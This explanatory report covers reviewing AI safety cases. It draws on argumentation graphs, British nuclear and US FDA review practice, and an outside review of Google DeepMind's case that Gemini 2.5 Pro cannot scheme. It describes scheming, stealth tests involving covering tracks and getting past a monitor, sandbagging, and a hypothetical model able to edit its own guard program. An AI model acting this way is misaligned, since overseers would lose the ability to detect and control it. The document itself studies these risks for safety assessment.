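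After three rounds, the case is better, though the developer has given up its original main argument. It is still unclear how well the staff can catch an attack, because nobody has yet run an unannounced drill. That ability matters more now that M is known to have the skill.

### Drawing the exchange as a graph

By the third round it takes some effort to work out which claims still stand. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced a way to calculate this. His method ignores what the arguments are about and considers only which ones attack which. Formally, an argumentation framework is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R is the set of attacks between them. Each argument is then in one of three states:

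- An argument is accepted if all of its attackers are rejected, or if it has none.
- An argument is rejected if at least one of its attackers is accepted.
- In all other cases the argument is undecided.

In M's review, let C be the claim that M lacks the skill. The first defeater, D1, is that M failed only because it could not install software. The developer's reply, R1, is that M failed again with its everyday permissions. The new defeater, D2, is that the repeated attacks stopped after an hour. D1 attacks C, R1 attacks D1, and D2 attacks R1, which gives a single chain:

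D2 → R1 → D1 → C

To find the state of C, start with the argument that nothing attacks and work along the chain. Nothing attacks D2, so it is accepted and R1 is rejected. D1 has now lost the only argument against it, so D1 is accepted and C is rejected. Without D2, nothing attacks R1. R1 is then accepted, D1 is rejected and C stands. The state of C flips with every move:

| Arguments so far | Accepted | Rejected |
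|---|---|---|
| C | C | None |
| C, D1 | D1 | C |
| C, D1, R1 | R1, C | D1 |
| C, D1, R1, D2 | D2, D1 | R1, C |

Suppose instead that the developer had answered D1 by simply insisting on C. Each argument would then attack the other, and under the most cautious version of Dung's method both would be undecided. For a safety case, that should count as a failure, since the burden of proof is on the developer. But the graph treats the two sides alike, so people have to add the burden of proof as a separate rule.

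The basic graph also does not represent the strength of evidence, so an accepted attack defeats its target completely whether it rests on a detailed log or a rumour. Nor does it have arrows for support, so it cannot show that M's second sub-claim might hold up the top-level claim after the first has failed. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, by Polberg and Hunter, compares the usual assumptions of these models with how people judge dialogues. Two of these assumptions are that people notice every relation between arguments and that three states are enough to describe their views. The results favour models that include degrees of belief and both support and attack.

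For a reviewer, the most serious omission is that a claim no one has examined gets the same status as a claim that has survived ten rounds. In the first row of the table, C is accepted because nobody has challenged it yet, and no calculation on the graph can reveal a challenge that nobody raised. The graph is good for bookkeeping, especially for showing that a closed challenge has reopened because someone defeated the reply, but it can't determine when the exchange should stop. In a simple chain, whoever makes the last unanswered move wins, and the other side may leave that move unanswered because the move is correct or because the money has run out.

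### How Britain's nuclear regulator runs the exchange

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has run exchanges of this kind for years through its Generic Design Assessment, which examines a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site or an operator. The process is voluntary, but nobody can install a reactor in Great Britain without a site licence from ONR, so the designer has good reason to answer its challenges.

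ONR sorts its questions into three tiers. A regulatory query is a request for clarification or more information and does not imply that anything is wrong. ONR raises a regulatory observation when it identifies a potential shortfall that the company must do new work to resolve, and a regulatory issue when it identifies a serious shortfall that could prevent ONR from accepting the design. It can move a query to a higher tier if the company fails to answer it properly, or start at a higher tier if the problem is clearly serious. Queries are information-seeking, while observations and issues are closer to persuasion, much as in the mixed model of Yuan, Kelly and Xu.

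For each observation or issue, the company writes a resolution plan that sets out what work it will do, how long this will take and which documents it will have to update. The plan commits the company to resolving the problem, but the company can later choose another way of doing so, which leaves the design work with the company.

The UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design proposed for a site in Essex, went through the whole process between January 2017 and January 2022. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) gives the counts, some of which include work by the Environment Agency, the regulator's partner in these assessments.

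| Part of the exchange | Number |
|---|---|
| Regulatory queries | 1,774, of which ONR raised 1,681 |
| Regulatory observations | 60, of which ONR raised 56 |
| Regulatory issues | 0 |
| Technical meetings | More than 900 |
| Design modifications | 95 |
| Findings left for the future operator | 243 |

The regulators sent about thirty queries for every observation of a potential shortfall, so most of the exchange consisted of gathering information. The assessment began with the company's main claims, moved on to the arguments for them, and reached the detailed evidence only in the last step. ONR raised 30 of its 56 observations before that step, while it was still concentrating on claims and arguments.

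Some of the exchange changed the reactor's design. In mechanical engineering, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) recorded that the company had improved the design of its fuel handling equipment and of the crane over the spent fuel pool. In these replies, the company conceded the point and changed the design. The 95 modifications are the best sign that the questions led to more than extra documents. The counts don't show how much safer the reactor became, or how many of the changes a single careful reading would have prompted. ONR also checked only samples of the more than 3,400 documents submitted in the last step, so it could have missed a fault in the rest.

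A design can still be accepted after a top-tier issue is raised against it. Hitachi-GE's UK Advanced Boiling Water Reactor had two such issues. The second, according to World Nuclear News' *UK ABWR clears last Regulatory Issue* (2017), concerned the probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how likely various accidents are. Hitachi-GE completed a resolution plan, ONR closed the issue in April 2017, and the design was accepted that December.

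### When is a challenge closed?

ONR closes an observation when the company has submitted everything it promised and ONR judges the material adequate. Both conditions are needed because a company could deliver every promised document without solving the problem, and an inspector could feel reassured after a good meeting even though half the documents never arrived.

In September 2018, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) raised one of its first observations on the UK HPR1000, asking for the safety case as a whole to be "suitable and sufficient". More than three years later, ONR applied both conditions in the letter that closed the observation, *Closure of Regulatory Observation RO-UKHPR1000-0004* (2021). It used the same wording in August 2026 to close an observation on a small reactor from Rolls-Royce. ONR's public table, *UK HPR1000 regulatory observations and resolution plans*, links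 all 60 observations to their plans and closure letters. Publication makes it harder to close a challenge quietly, because an outside engineer can compare what ONR asked for with what the company promised.

If the company disagrees with the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), ONR's guidance allows it to take its objection up ONR's management line as far as the Chief Nuclear Inspector, and then ask for a formal review of how ONR reached the decision. This appeal is limited because ONR conducts the review itself. Where an AI developer and its reviewers have no such arrangement, they can write down both positions and pass them to whoever makes decisions about the system. Neither side should be able to close a disputed challenge alone.

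A review can finish with some challenges still open. ONR found the UK HPR1000 design acceptable subject to assessment of the actual site and resolution of the 243 findings. Those findings concern the detailed design and the site, and the future operator has to resolve them. Similarly, the reviewer of M's case might accept it on condition that the company holds an unannounced drill before M starts its new work. For that condition to be effective, someone must be responsible for the drill, and M must not start the work without it.

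### How closure goes wrong

A challenge can end through attrition without being settled. M's developer might answer one question with 600 pages of logs, and the reviewer, with two days left, might let the matter drop. On Dung's graph the reply would then have no attacker and the claim would stand. A challenge that the reviewer had no time to pursue should therefore stay open, with that reason recorded. Reviewers can also wear developers down by sending so many minor questions that nobody gets to the serious ones. ONR's tiers help here because they separate requests for information from shortfalls. ONR is also unusually hard to exhaust, since it had more than 40 specialist inspectors on the last step of the UK HPR1000 assessment and can charge the company for the outside contractors it hires.

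A reply may also satisfy the wording of a challenge without resolving the doubt behind it. Suppose the challenge record says that an unannounced drill would answer the doubt about M's staff. The developer runs a drill without announcing it, but does so in the first week of the quarter, when the company has always held its drills, so the staff expect it. The reply meets the stated test, but the doubt remains. Nuclear Engineering International reported that when ONR closed the issue on Hitachi-GE's reactor, it was satisfied that the company had done enough "to meet the intent" of the issue. Judging intent gives the reviewer more discretion, and a developer may fairly complain that the requirement has changed. The grounds in the challenge record limit that discretion because they include the reason for the drill, and both sides can check the reply against it.

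Reviewers who help too much become co-authors. If M's reviewer had suggested the guard program, described how to build it and then judged whether it worked, the reviewer would have been judging their own idea, with the confirmation bias that outsiders were supposed to correct. Refusing all help would be wasteful, though, because the reviewer may know exactly what is wrong. ONR's practice is a reasonable compromise in which ONR describes the shortfall and the company proposes the remedy. ONR sometimes runs its own calculations, but under its guidance these do not replace or supplement the company's analysis. For an important repair, a developer can also bring in a reviewer who took no part in the earlier rounds.

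The exchange can also go on forever, because every reply may create a new defeater and every change to the system may undermine evidence the reviewer has already accepted. The guard on M's payment system, for example, could raise alarms that distract the staff from other kinds of attack. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) limits this in two ways. It agrees a cut-off date in each step for new information, including answers to its questions, and it expects the company to freeze the design on a fixed date and keep later changes to a minimum. ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations* warns companies that significant changes to the design or the safety case during an assessment will prolong it.

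A cut-off date can itself encourage attrition, because a developer can delay until it arrives. The date should therefore end the round but leave unanswered challenges open. If one of them could change the top-level claim, the reviewer reports that the developer has not established the claim, and the developer can ask for more time, narrow the claim or wait. A serious challenge should still count if it arrives after the date. For example, if M's reviewer learns the day after the cut-off that M can reach the guard after all, nobody should run M on the basis of the closed review.

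## What should be settled before anyone weighs the evidence?

The developer did not limit "in this use" to internal tools until the second round of M's review. The reviewer could have raised this at the start, without reading any logs, by asking what M's code was for.

Before weighing the evidence, the reviewer does a scope check to establish which decision, harm, system, use and period the safety case covers, and whether any parts are missing. The answers determine which evidence is worth reading.

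In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how an outside team tried to establish what that argument covered and found that most questions about its scope were unanswered. The team worked almost entirely from published documents, so Google DeepMind may have had answers that it did not publish.

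### The decision and the harm

The decision a safety case supports determines how strict a reviewer should be, since a case for releasing a model needs stronger evidence than a case that tries out a method. The outside team could not tell which kind it was reading. Google DeepMind cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests a link to the release, but its later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Each reviewer listed purposes the company might have had, and the combined list had 14 entries, from supporting a deployment decision to preventing regulation.

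The review team applied the standards for a deployment decision. If Google DeepMind only meant to publish research, some of the criticism is too harsh. If the decision the document is meant to support is left open, a developer can also present the document as proof that a model was safe to release and answer any objection by calling it a research exercise.

A safety case also has to state which kinds of harm it covers. In Google DeepMind's diagram, the top-level claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. In the text, the company's researchers usually wrote about severe harm "via scheming", and in the abstract they called the model "almost certainly incapable" of it. The claim in the diagram also covers a misaligned model that does damage openly. The reviewers understood that the company had chosen the broad wording deliberately, because it expected human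 oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. But a reviewer who accepts the broad claim should ask for evidence about every route to severe harm, and the company's evidence concerned scheming.

The team could not tell whether two kinds of harm were in scope: harm from honest mistakes, and harm from a person misusing a model that was also scheming. Combinations like the second are easy to overlook. For example, a company that writes separate safety cases for misuse and misalignment may have none that covers the two occurring together.

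Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in its safety case. Elsewhere it described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers answered that until society agrees on a threshold, the company must state the scale of harm its case covers. For their own work, they chose a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

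The reviewers based these figures on a British government risk scale and New York's RAISE Act, but the act has a lower threshold for casualties, at more than 50 people dead or severely injured. An accident that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under the act but less than severe in the review. The reviewers also did not keep strictly to their own limit, because their historical examples of severe harm include a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 that cost about $460 million. Without an agreed threshold, two people can argue about whether a model is safe when they really disagree about how much damage counts as severe.

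### What the system includes

In daily use, M includes the trained model, its tools, notes from earlier jobs, its permissions, and the staff who monitor it. Changing any of these can change the risk. A new tool may give M an ability it lacked in the tests, and good monitoring may prevent harm that M could otherwise do.

The outside team could not tell whether Google DeepMind's claim was about the model alone or also about its tools, its memory, its guardrails and the software that lets it work in steps. Nor had the company specified how many copies would run, how much they could do without human approval, or what would happen to the claim after an update. To get further, the reviewers drew their own model of the system, with 11 components in four layers:

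- the people who set the tasks and review the work
- the software that directs the agent, assembles its prompts and stores its memory
- the language model itself
- the controls and tools, including access rules, monitors and logs.

By their account, Google DeepMind's tests covered one of the 11, the language model. The company argued partly from the model's poor grasp of its own situation, but a model that cannot work out where it is running might find the answer in a prompt or in notes left by an earlier job. The conclusion about the system could then be wrong even if the tests were right about the model.

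*Safety Cases*, the 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues, has developers divide a system with many parts into subsystems, such as an agent together with a classifier that monitors its outputs. They ask whether each subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome on its own, and then whether several could do so together. In the third round of M's review, the reviewer noticed that M could edit the guard program meant to stop it. This fault lies in how two parts interact, and a diagram of the system would have revealed it as soon as the developer proposed the guard.

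### Where it runs, who uses it and for how long

Google DeepMind wrote that its safety case applied to "internal deployment". This could mean use within one AI laboratory or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome. A mistake in a research script might waste a week, but one in an Android update could reach billions of phones, so the reviewers could not judge how strong the evidence had to be until they knew which meaning was intended.

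Besides the laboratory's name, the reviewers wanted to know which teams would use the model, for which tasks, with what access and under whose supervision. They pointed out that the barriers between the laboratory and the rest of Google might be weaker than those between Google and the internet, so a model officially confined to the laboratory could still affect the wider company.

The safety case also did not tie its period of validity to anything measurable. Google DeepMind expected it to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. But the case relied on the model lacking abilities such as planning, awareness of its own situation and a sense of what people are thinking, and the company's engineers had commercial reasons to improve these because they make a model more useful. A fixed date cannot protect against a jump in ability in the second month. The reviewers recommended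 naming events that would force a reassessment, such as a model update, a sudden rise in test results, wider use or news of a new threat. A date is still useful as a backstop for changes too gradual to set off any of these triggers.

M's developer could have answered all five questions before the first round:

| Question | Possible answer for M |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether M may go on writing code for the company's tools and products |
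| Harm | A loss above $1 billion from one incident, whether M causes it deliberately or by mistake |
| System | The current version of M, with its coding tools, its notes from past jobs and the staff who watch it |
| Use | Jobs set by the company's 30 software engineers, on the company's own network |
| Period | Six months, or until M gets a new version, a new tool or new users |

None of these answers depends on a test result. Because the first row includes the word "products", the reviewer can see at once that covering only attacks on the company's own network is incomplete.

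### Are the parts all there?

Even a well-defined claim may come without the records a reviewer needs to test it. In older safety-critical industries, engineers prepare these records alongside the safety case. Four of them matter most before anyone weighs the evidence.

A hazard log lists what could go wrong, with the causes, consequences and severity of each hazard. Without one, a reviewer who thinks of a new danger cannot tell whether the developer dismissed it or never considered it. Google DeepMind described three dangers, in which a model sabotages code, research or decisions. The reviewers called this a useful starting point but found no structured log and no argument that the list was complete.

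A risk target is the highest chance of harm that the company will tolerate over a stated period. If M's two original safeguards are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%, which is low enough for a target of 1% but too high for a target of 0.1%. Without a target, nobody can say whether the developer needs more evidence.

A criticality rating sets how rigorous the work must be. Engineers usually base it on how severe the harm could be, how many people or systems it could reach, and how well someone could control it once it began. Google DeepMind published no rating, so the reviewers made their own. They rated the criticality "high" because the harm was severe, the model might be widely used, and scheming is by definition hard to notice. They wrote that a similar profile in cars or aircraft would call for the strictest engineering standards.

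Finally, a residual risk assessment estimates what danger remains after all the safeguards and explains why it is acceptable. Google DeepMind listed several defeaters to its own argument and still expected the argument to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the risk those defeaters left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

Some of these records may exist inside the company. A developer that has to keep them secret can still disclose that they exist, explain what they contribute to the argument and show them to trusted reviewers.

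Reviewers can also fill the gaps themselves, as the outside team did with the system model, the hazards and the criticality rating. This teaches them a great deal about the system, but they end up testing a mixture of the developer's argument and their own guesses. The developer can then dismiss an unwelcome finding by rejecting the guess behind it.

### How much a first reading reveals

All six members of the outside team read Google DeepMind's case separately and noted their doubts before the structured review began. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, those notes, at least when pooled, already contained many of the points the team later developed. The team could also already see that the case was incomplete. When they reread the notes at the end of the project, they found a few significant doubts that six weeks of structured work had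 not developed, including whether the developer was arguing from inability or from human control of the model.

The team had no close exchange with Google DeepMind. They wrote that if they had, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing risk analysis and system model before going further. Instead, they spent about four person-months on a single round.

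This is one team's recollection of one case, and people who know how a review ended may remember their first doubts as clearer than they were. Team members with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety engineering also found more on the first pass, so a company that gives the scope check to its most junior reviewer would probably lose much of the benefit.

### The "refuse to accept" check for medical devices

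The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used a formal check of this kind for years. To sell many types of medical device, a company sends the FDA a 510(k) submission arguing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA staff first check whether the submission contains what specialists will need to judge that argument.

FDA's *Refuse to Accept Policy for 510(k)s* (2022) sets out a check that comes before the full review. The reviewer begins with preliminary questions, such as whether the product is a medical device and whether this is the right type of application for it. The reviewer then works through a checklist that includes the device description, the labelling and the performance tests. For each item, the company must supply the information or explain why it does not apply. The reviewer checks only whether the information or explanation is there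 and leaves its quality to the full review.

FDA has 15 calendar days to do this, and there are three possible outcomes:

- FDA accepts the submission, and the full review begins.
- FDA refuses it and sends the company the completed checklist, with the missing items marked. The company has 180 days to supply them, without a new fee. FDA then has another 15 days to check the reply.
- FDA does not finish in time, and the submission goes on to full review anyway.

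The last rule prevents the check from delaying a submission when a reviewer is too busy to do it. FDA loses little, because its staff can still ask for any missing item during the full review. Staff can also ask informally for a small missing item within the 15 days, so they don't have to refuse the submission over it.

FDA tightened the check at the end of 2012. The old checklists had dealt mostly with administrative matters and left out content that reviewers needed, so FDA accepted many inadequate submissions and its staff spent a lot of time writing long letters to ask for the rest. When FDA studied those letters in 2011, it found that the number per submission had been rising. Eisenhart, of the consultancy Emergo Group, reported that 83% of the submissions in one sample and 82% in another had at least one quality problem. In the first sample, of 100 submissions, about 52% described the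 device inadequately and about 26% were unclear or wrong about what it was for, according to MedCity News. These problems are closely related to the questions of what an AI system includes and where people will use it.

### Did the check save any work?

Medtech Insight's *Industry, FDA Start To Settle Into 510(k) Refuse-To-Accept Program* reported that, under the stricter check, FDA turned away almost 60% of the submissions from fiscal year 2013 at least once. Companies complained that the agency was going too far. Acceptance rates then rose, either because companies got better at passing or because FDA grew more lenient. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that FDA accepted 64% of traditional 510(k)s at the first attempt in fiscal year 2015 and 71% two years later.

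The best sign that the stricter check helped is a fall in the share of cases in which FDA had to ask questions a second time. MD+DI's *The Top 10 510(k) Trends Since 2000* put that share at 35% in 2010. Dickinson (2014) put it at nearly a third in 2012, just before the stricter check, and at less than one in ten in early 2014. A steep fall after two years of little change is what one would expect if companies had begun to supply the basics at the start. However, FDA also agreed new performance goals with the industry in 2012, which may explain some of the fall.

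It is less clear that the check saves time. Dickinson reported that the average total time to a decision fell from 144 days in 2012 to a projected 114 in 2014, but for submissions received in fiscal year 2023 the average was back at 141 days. Measured times can also make the check look more effective than it is, because FDA's review clock starts only when an acceptable version arrives.

A second change allows another comparison. FDA's *510(k) Submission Process* says that since October 2023 companies have had to submit nearly all 510(k)s through an electronic template called eSTAR. Because FDA expects a properly prepared template to produce a complete submission, it now gives these files a technical screening instead of a refuse-to-accept review. The results below are from FDA figures that run to June 2026.

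| Fiscal year received | Turned back at the first check | Average review cycles | Average total days to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20.5% | 1.67 | 141 |
| 2024 | 5.4% | 1.69 | 144 |
| 2025 | 7.2% | 1.69 | 141 |

After the template took over at the start of fiscal year 2024, the share of submissions turned back fell by about three-quarters, but the amount of work afterwards stayed the same. The template probably prevents the omissions that staff used to catch. Another possible explanation is that many of the old refusals were for omissions that made little difference to the review.

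A form that authors complete while writing seems at least as good as a check that sends back finished documents. AI developers could likewise receive the scope questions before they start writing a safety case. Still, FDA later accepted most of the submissions it first turned back in fiscal year 2023 (659 of 781).

### What a screen could save: an illustrative calculation

Suppose that a full review of an AI safety case costs F = 4 person-months, as the review of Google DeepMind's case did, and that a scope check costs s = 0.25, or about a week of one person's time. A share p of cases has a scope fault so serious that reviewers would have to repeat the full review after the developer repaired it. The expected cost per case is then:

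Without a scope check: F(1 + p)

With a scope check: F + s(1 + p)

If half of all cases have a serious scope fault, p is 0.5, and review takes an average of 4 × 1.5 = 6 person-months without the check and 4 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 4.375 with it. The check saves time on average when p is greater than s/(F − s), which is 0.25/3.75, or about one case in fifteen.

The calculation assumes that the check catches every such fault, that the developer repairs each one on the first attempt, and that a repeated review takes the reviewers as much time as the original. It counts only the reviewers' time, not the cost of delay to the developer.

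The result depends most on the assumption about repeated reviews. Reviewers who already know the system might need only one month the second time, in which case the check is worthwhile only when p is above one-third. The result depends less on how many faults the check misses. With the original figures and p at 0.5, the check would need to catch about one serious fault in five to be worthwhile.

Nobody knows p for AI safety cases, but the device figures suggest it could be well above 0.07. FDA's samples came from a study of its letters asking for more information, so they may over-represent weak submissions. However, 77% of the submissions it received in 2010 drew at least one such letter, so even if every other submission had described its device perfectly, about 40% of the total (0.77 × 0.52) would have had an inadequate description. Many of those faults would have taken a page to fix,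 without a full repeat, so 40% is better treated as a ceiling than an estimate.

### Can a checklist do harm?

People can sometimes pass a checklist just by filling in the boxes. Under FDA's policy, a submission passes if the required information is present, even if it is poor, and MedTech Dive reported that 63% of 510(k)s still drew a request for more information in their first review cycle in 2019 and early 2020. An AI developer could define severe harm as "harm that society would regard as severe" and satisfy a careless reviewer. A better check would require answers that rule something out. The reviewer can describe a specific event, such as two mistakes by M that cost $600 million each, and ask whether the case covers it, because a developer that cannot answer has not defined the harm.

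A quick check of the answers can turn into a hurried version of the full review. FDA Law Blog's *The Rise of eSTAR for Medical Device De Novo Submissions* (2023) complains that the refuse-to-accept review sometimes went beyond administrative matters into questions of substance. In fiscal year 2023, the FDA office that handles eye, breathing and dental devices, among others, turned back 44% of submissions at the first check, compared with about 16% for the other offices combined. Weaker submissions and stricter staff may each explain some of that gap. For AI, reviewers should refuse a case only over gaps that two of them, working separately, would both recognise. They can record everything else as a challenge for the full review.

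Early rejection can also hide substantive faults. If M's reviewer sends the case back because "in time" is undefined, the developer may spend a month on definitions before anyone mentions that the tests barred M from installing software. The public may also misread the result, since "incomplete" sounds like a paperwork problem even when the missing part is the whole argument about a serious danger. The reviewer should therefore attach any serious doubts from the first reading to the decision, marked as uninvestigated. This takes little effort and lets the developer work on the tests and the definitions together. If the case is accepted for review, it also makes the developer less likely to treat acceptance as a sign that the evidence is good.

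Scope can change after a case has passed the check. FDA does not repeat its acceptance review when a company sends more information during the full review. It does check for one kind of change at the start, by asking whether the device and its intended use still match any earlier FDA ruling on which part of the agency should handle the device. If the company has changed either, that ruling may no longer apply.

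An AI safety case that goes through several rounds needs such a comparison more often. By the end of M's third round, the developer had narrowed the use to internal tools and added a guard program to the system. Two rows of the scope table were then out of date, and the hazard log needed an entry for a failure of the guard. Whenever the developer narrows a claim or changes the system in a reply, the reviewer should go back over the affected scope questions, which takes only hours. The reviewer should also compare the final claim with the original decision. M's board wanted to know whether M could go on writing code for both tools and products, and a sound case about internal tools doesn't cover products.

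## What did the outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case find?

Many of the scope questions about Google DeepMind's safety case had no published answer, but the outside team still examined its argument and evidence. They found that the argument depended on a premise about human oversight that had almost no support. They judged that the tests moderately supported claims about how Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved in them, but only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the abilities needed for scheming.

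### The argument under review

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the case in May 2025, in a paper called *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It is an inability argument about two skills. Stealth is the ability to get around human oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use details of the model's own deployment. With H for severe harm, S for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and A for at least basic situational awareness, the argument runs:

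1. A misaligned model can cause H only if it has both S and A.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks S or lacks A.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause H.

The logic is valid, and showing that the model lacks one skill is enough. Google DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own threat modelling, and the second with five stealth tests and eleven situational awareness tests. In a stealth test called Strategic Rule Breaking, the model works as a customer support agent and can close tickets faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In an awareness test called Max Tokens, the model has to notice that its settings allow only very short outputs and change those settings before it can finish its task.

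The reviewers approved of much of Google DeepMind's work. The argument avoids the harder problem of proving that a model's aims are good, the company released its tests for others to use, and its researchers listed many of the doubts about their own case.

### How the review worked

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* appeared in April 2026. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, which comes to roughly four person-months for one round. Before they started, Phuong clarified what the top-level claim was meant to cover. Near the end, the company had a chance to comment on a draft. The work went in this order:

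1. The team studied safety cases, the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation and the Assurance 2.0 method.
2. Each member read the case alone and wrote down concerns.
3. The team analysed the scope and purpose of the case and checked its structure and logic.
4. They built their own model of the system.
5. They brainstormed routes to severe harm and worked out four of them.
6. In parallel, members weighed the evidence, looked for counter-examples and read the research that Google DeepMind had cited.
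7. They brainstormed counter-cases and developed the best three.

The reviewers did not run the tests in any of these steps, although Google DeepMind had released them. They took the results as given and judged what those results could show.

### The premise about human oversight

Google DeepMind argued that a model would need such a high level of stealth by comparing it to human employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. In its diagram, Google DeepMind states the premise as "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" and cites "threat modelling and examples" as support. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph that they described as an intuitive analogy.

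The analogy rests on three assumptions: that ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, that developers will watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch staff, and that agents resemble staff in the ways that matter for oversight. Google DeepMind's researchers had themselves listed reasons to doubt the second and third. Economic pressure might lead a developer to accept weaker oversight. An agent might also work faster than people can check, have more chances to do harm, or write code that its reviewers cannot follow.

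If these doubts are sound, the tests checked for the wrong level of skill, because a model could be far less skilled than the best humans and still get past the oversight it would actually face.

The claim that a model needs basic situational awareness to scheme had better support, but less than the company suggested. Google DeepMind described it as expert consensus and cited works by Ajeya Cotra and by Richard Ngo and colleagues. The reviewers agreed that these works support the view that a model needs some awareness to scheme deliberately, but found that they don't settle how much. A prompt can also supply what the model fails to work out, so showing that it lacks awareness would not be enough. The reviewers therefore recommended that Google DeepMind argue that the model lacks both skills, not just one.

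### Two accidents as counter-examples

The reviewers also challenged the oversight premise directly, with two examples of people causing severe harm under ordinary oversight. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more, although the headline of the article they cite gives "up to £2.3bn". In 2012, a faulty software release at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. In both cases, a single change got through the usual controls without any stealth.

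Knight Capital lost about $460 million, which is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. By their definition, only CrowdStrike is a counter-example, but one is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen.

However, both events were accidents, while Google DeepMind's argument concerns a model that hides what it is doing. The accidents are relevant to part of that argument because they show that one accepted change can cause enormous damage. A saboteur might therefore have to fool the checkers only once, and only until the change went live. But the accidents don't show that a clumsy saboteur could do this. The engineers at CrowdStrike had nothing to conceal, whereas a saboteur has to find a harmful change, submit it knowingly and perhaps answer questions about it. The accidents also don't show how many deliberate attempts ordinary oversight stops.

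The reviewers briefly mention a better example in an appendix. The French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after one of its traders deliberately hid unauthorised bets. The reviewers group this with the two accidents as a failure of oversight that did not require covert behaviour at the level of the most skilled humans. They don't argue for this claim, and Google DeepMind could reply that anyone who evades a bank's controls for months is exceptionally skilled.

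Ordinary oversight may not be good enough for AI agents, even if it fails very rarely. Suppose one change in ten million gets past the checks and causes severe harm. A company whose staff make 1,000 changes a day would expect this about once every 27 years. If AI agents made 100,000 changes a day under the same checks, it would happen about once every 100 days. A long record of safe work by people would therefore be weak evidence that the same checks are enough for agents.

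### How much the tests support

Two members of the team weighed the evidence using confirmation theory, the approach behind I. J. Good's measure. They sorted their judgements of each claim into five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on the stealth tasks | Moderate |
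| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient awareness | Weak |

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the support. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other, it had to get past an automated monitor. A stealthy model should do well at both. Strategic Rule Breaking was less informative because a model could fail it through poor planning. The other two tests depended heavily on things other than stealth, such as how persuasive the model was.

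The reviewers counted the eleven situational awareness tests as only about three distinct tests, because nine of them required the model to realise that it could not finish without changing a configuration file. This overlap weakens the evidence that the model lacks awareness. Suppose that a model with situational awareness would fail any one test half the time, while a model without it would always fail. If all eleven tests were independent, eleven failures would be 2^11, or about 2,000, times more likely from the model without awareness. With three independent tests, the figure is 8. If an aware model would recognise the tests and fail on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, the figure drops to 1. Google DeepMind acknowledged that possibility, but the reviewers found that the company had taken no steps to rule it out.

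The wider claims also did poorly because Google DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself and in single sessions. A model in daily use might build up knowledge of its situation over many sessions.

The labels in the table should be read with some caution. The two members found the exercise valuable because it forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* says the exercise's outputs "were not directly useful". They published no numbers because the likelihoods were highly subjective and the tests overlapped, so there is no fixed line between "moderate" and "weak", and two other people might have drawn it elsewhere. The team also treated two of the stealth tests as close to neutral when weighing the evidence, but counted them as weak evidence against Google DeepMind in a counter-case. The general pattern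 is more reliable than the labels, because failing a set of tasks will always be better evidence about those tasks than about everything a model might do in use.

### The three counter-cases

In each counter-case, the reviewers argued that Google DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. They did not argue that severe harm would occur.

The first counter-case has six arguments about the tests, and the reviewers held that any one of them would be enough on its own if it were strong. Some repeat the doubts about narrow tests and sandbagging. Another is that tests record only what a model does, so they cannot distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it but does not act on it.

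The reviewers' most demanding claim is that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which engineers have no known way to demonstrate by testing a system from the outside. If n independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the chance of failure per trial is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion flawless trials, all under realistic conditions. The reviewers don't say whether their figure is per task, per hour or per year. Whatever the unit, the standard would rule out any safety case for such a system that rests on behavioural tests alone, so the objection is more to that type of argument than to this example.

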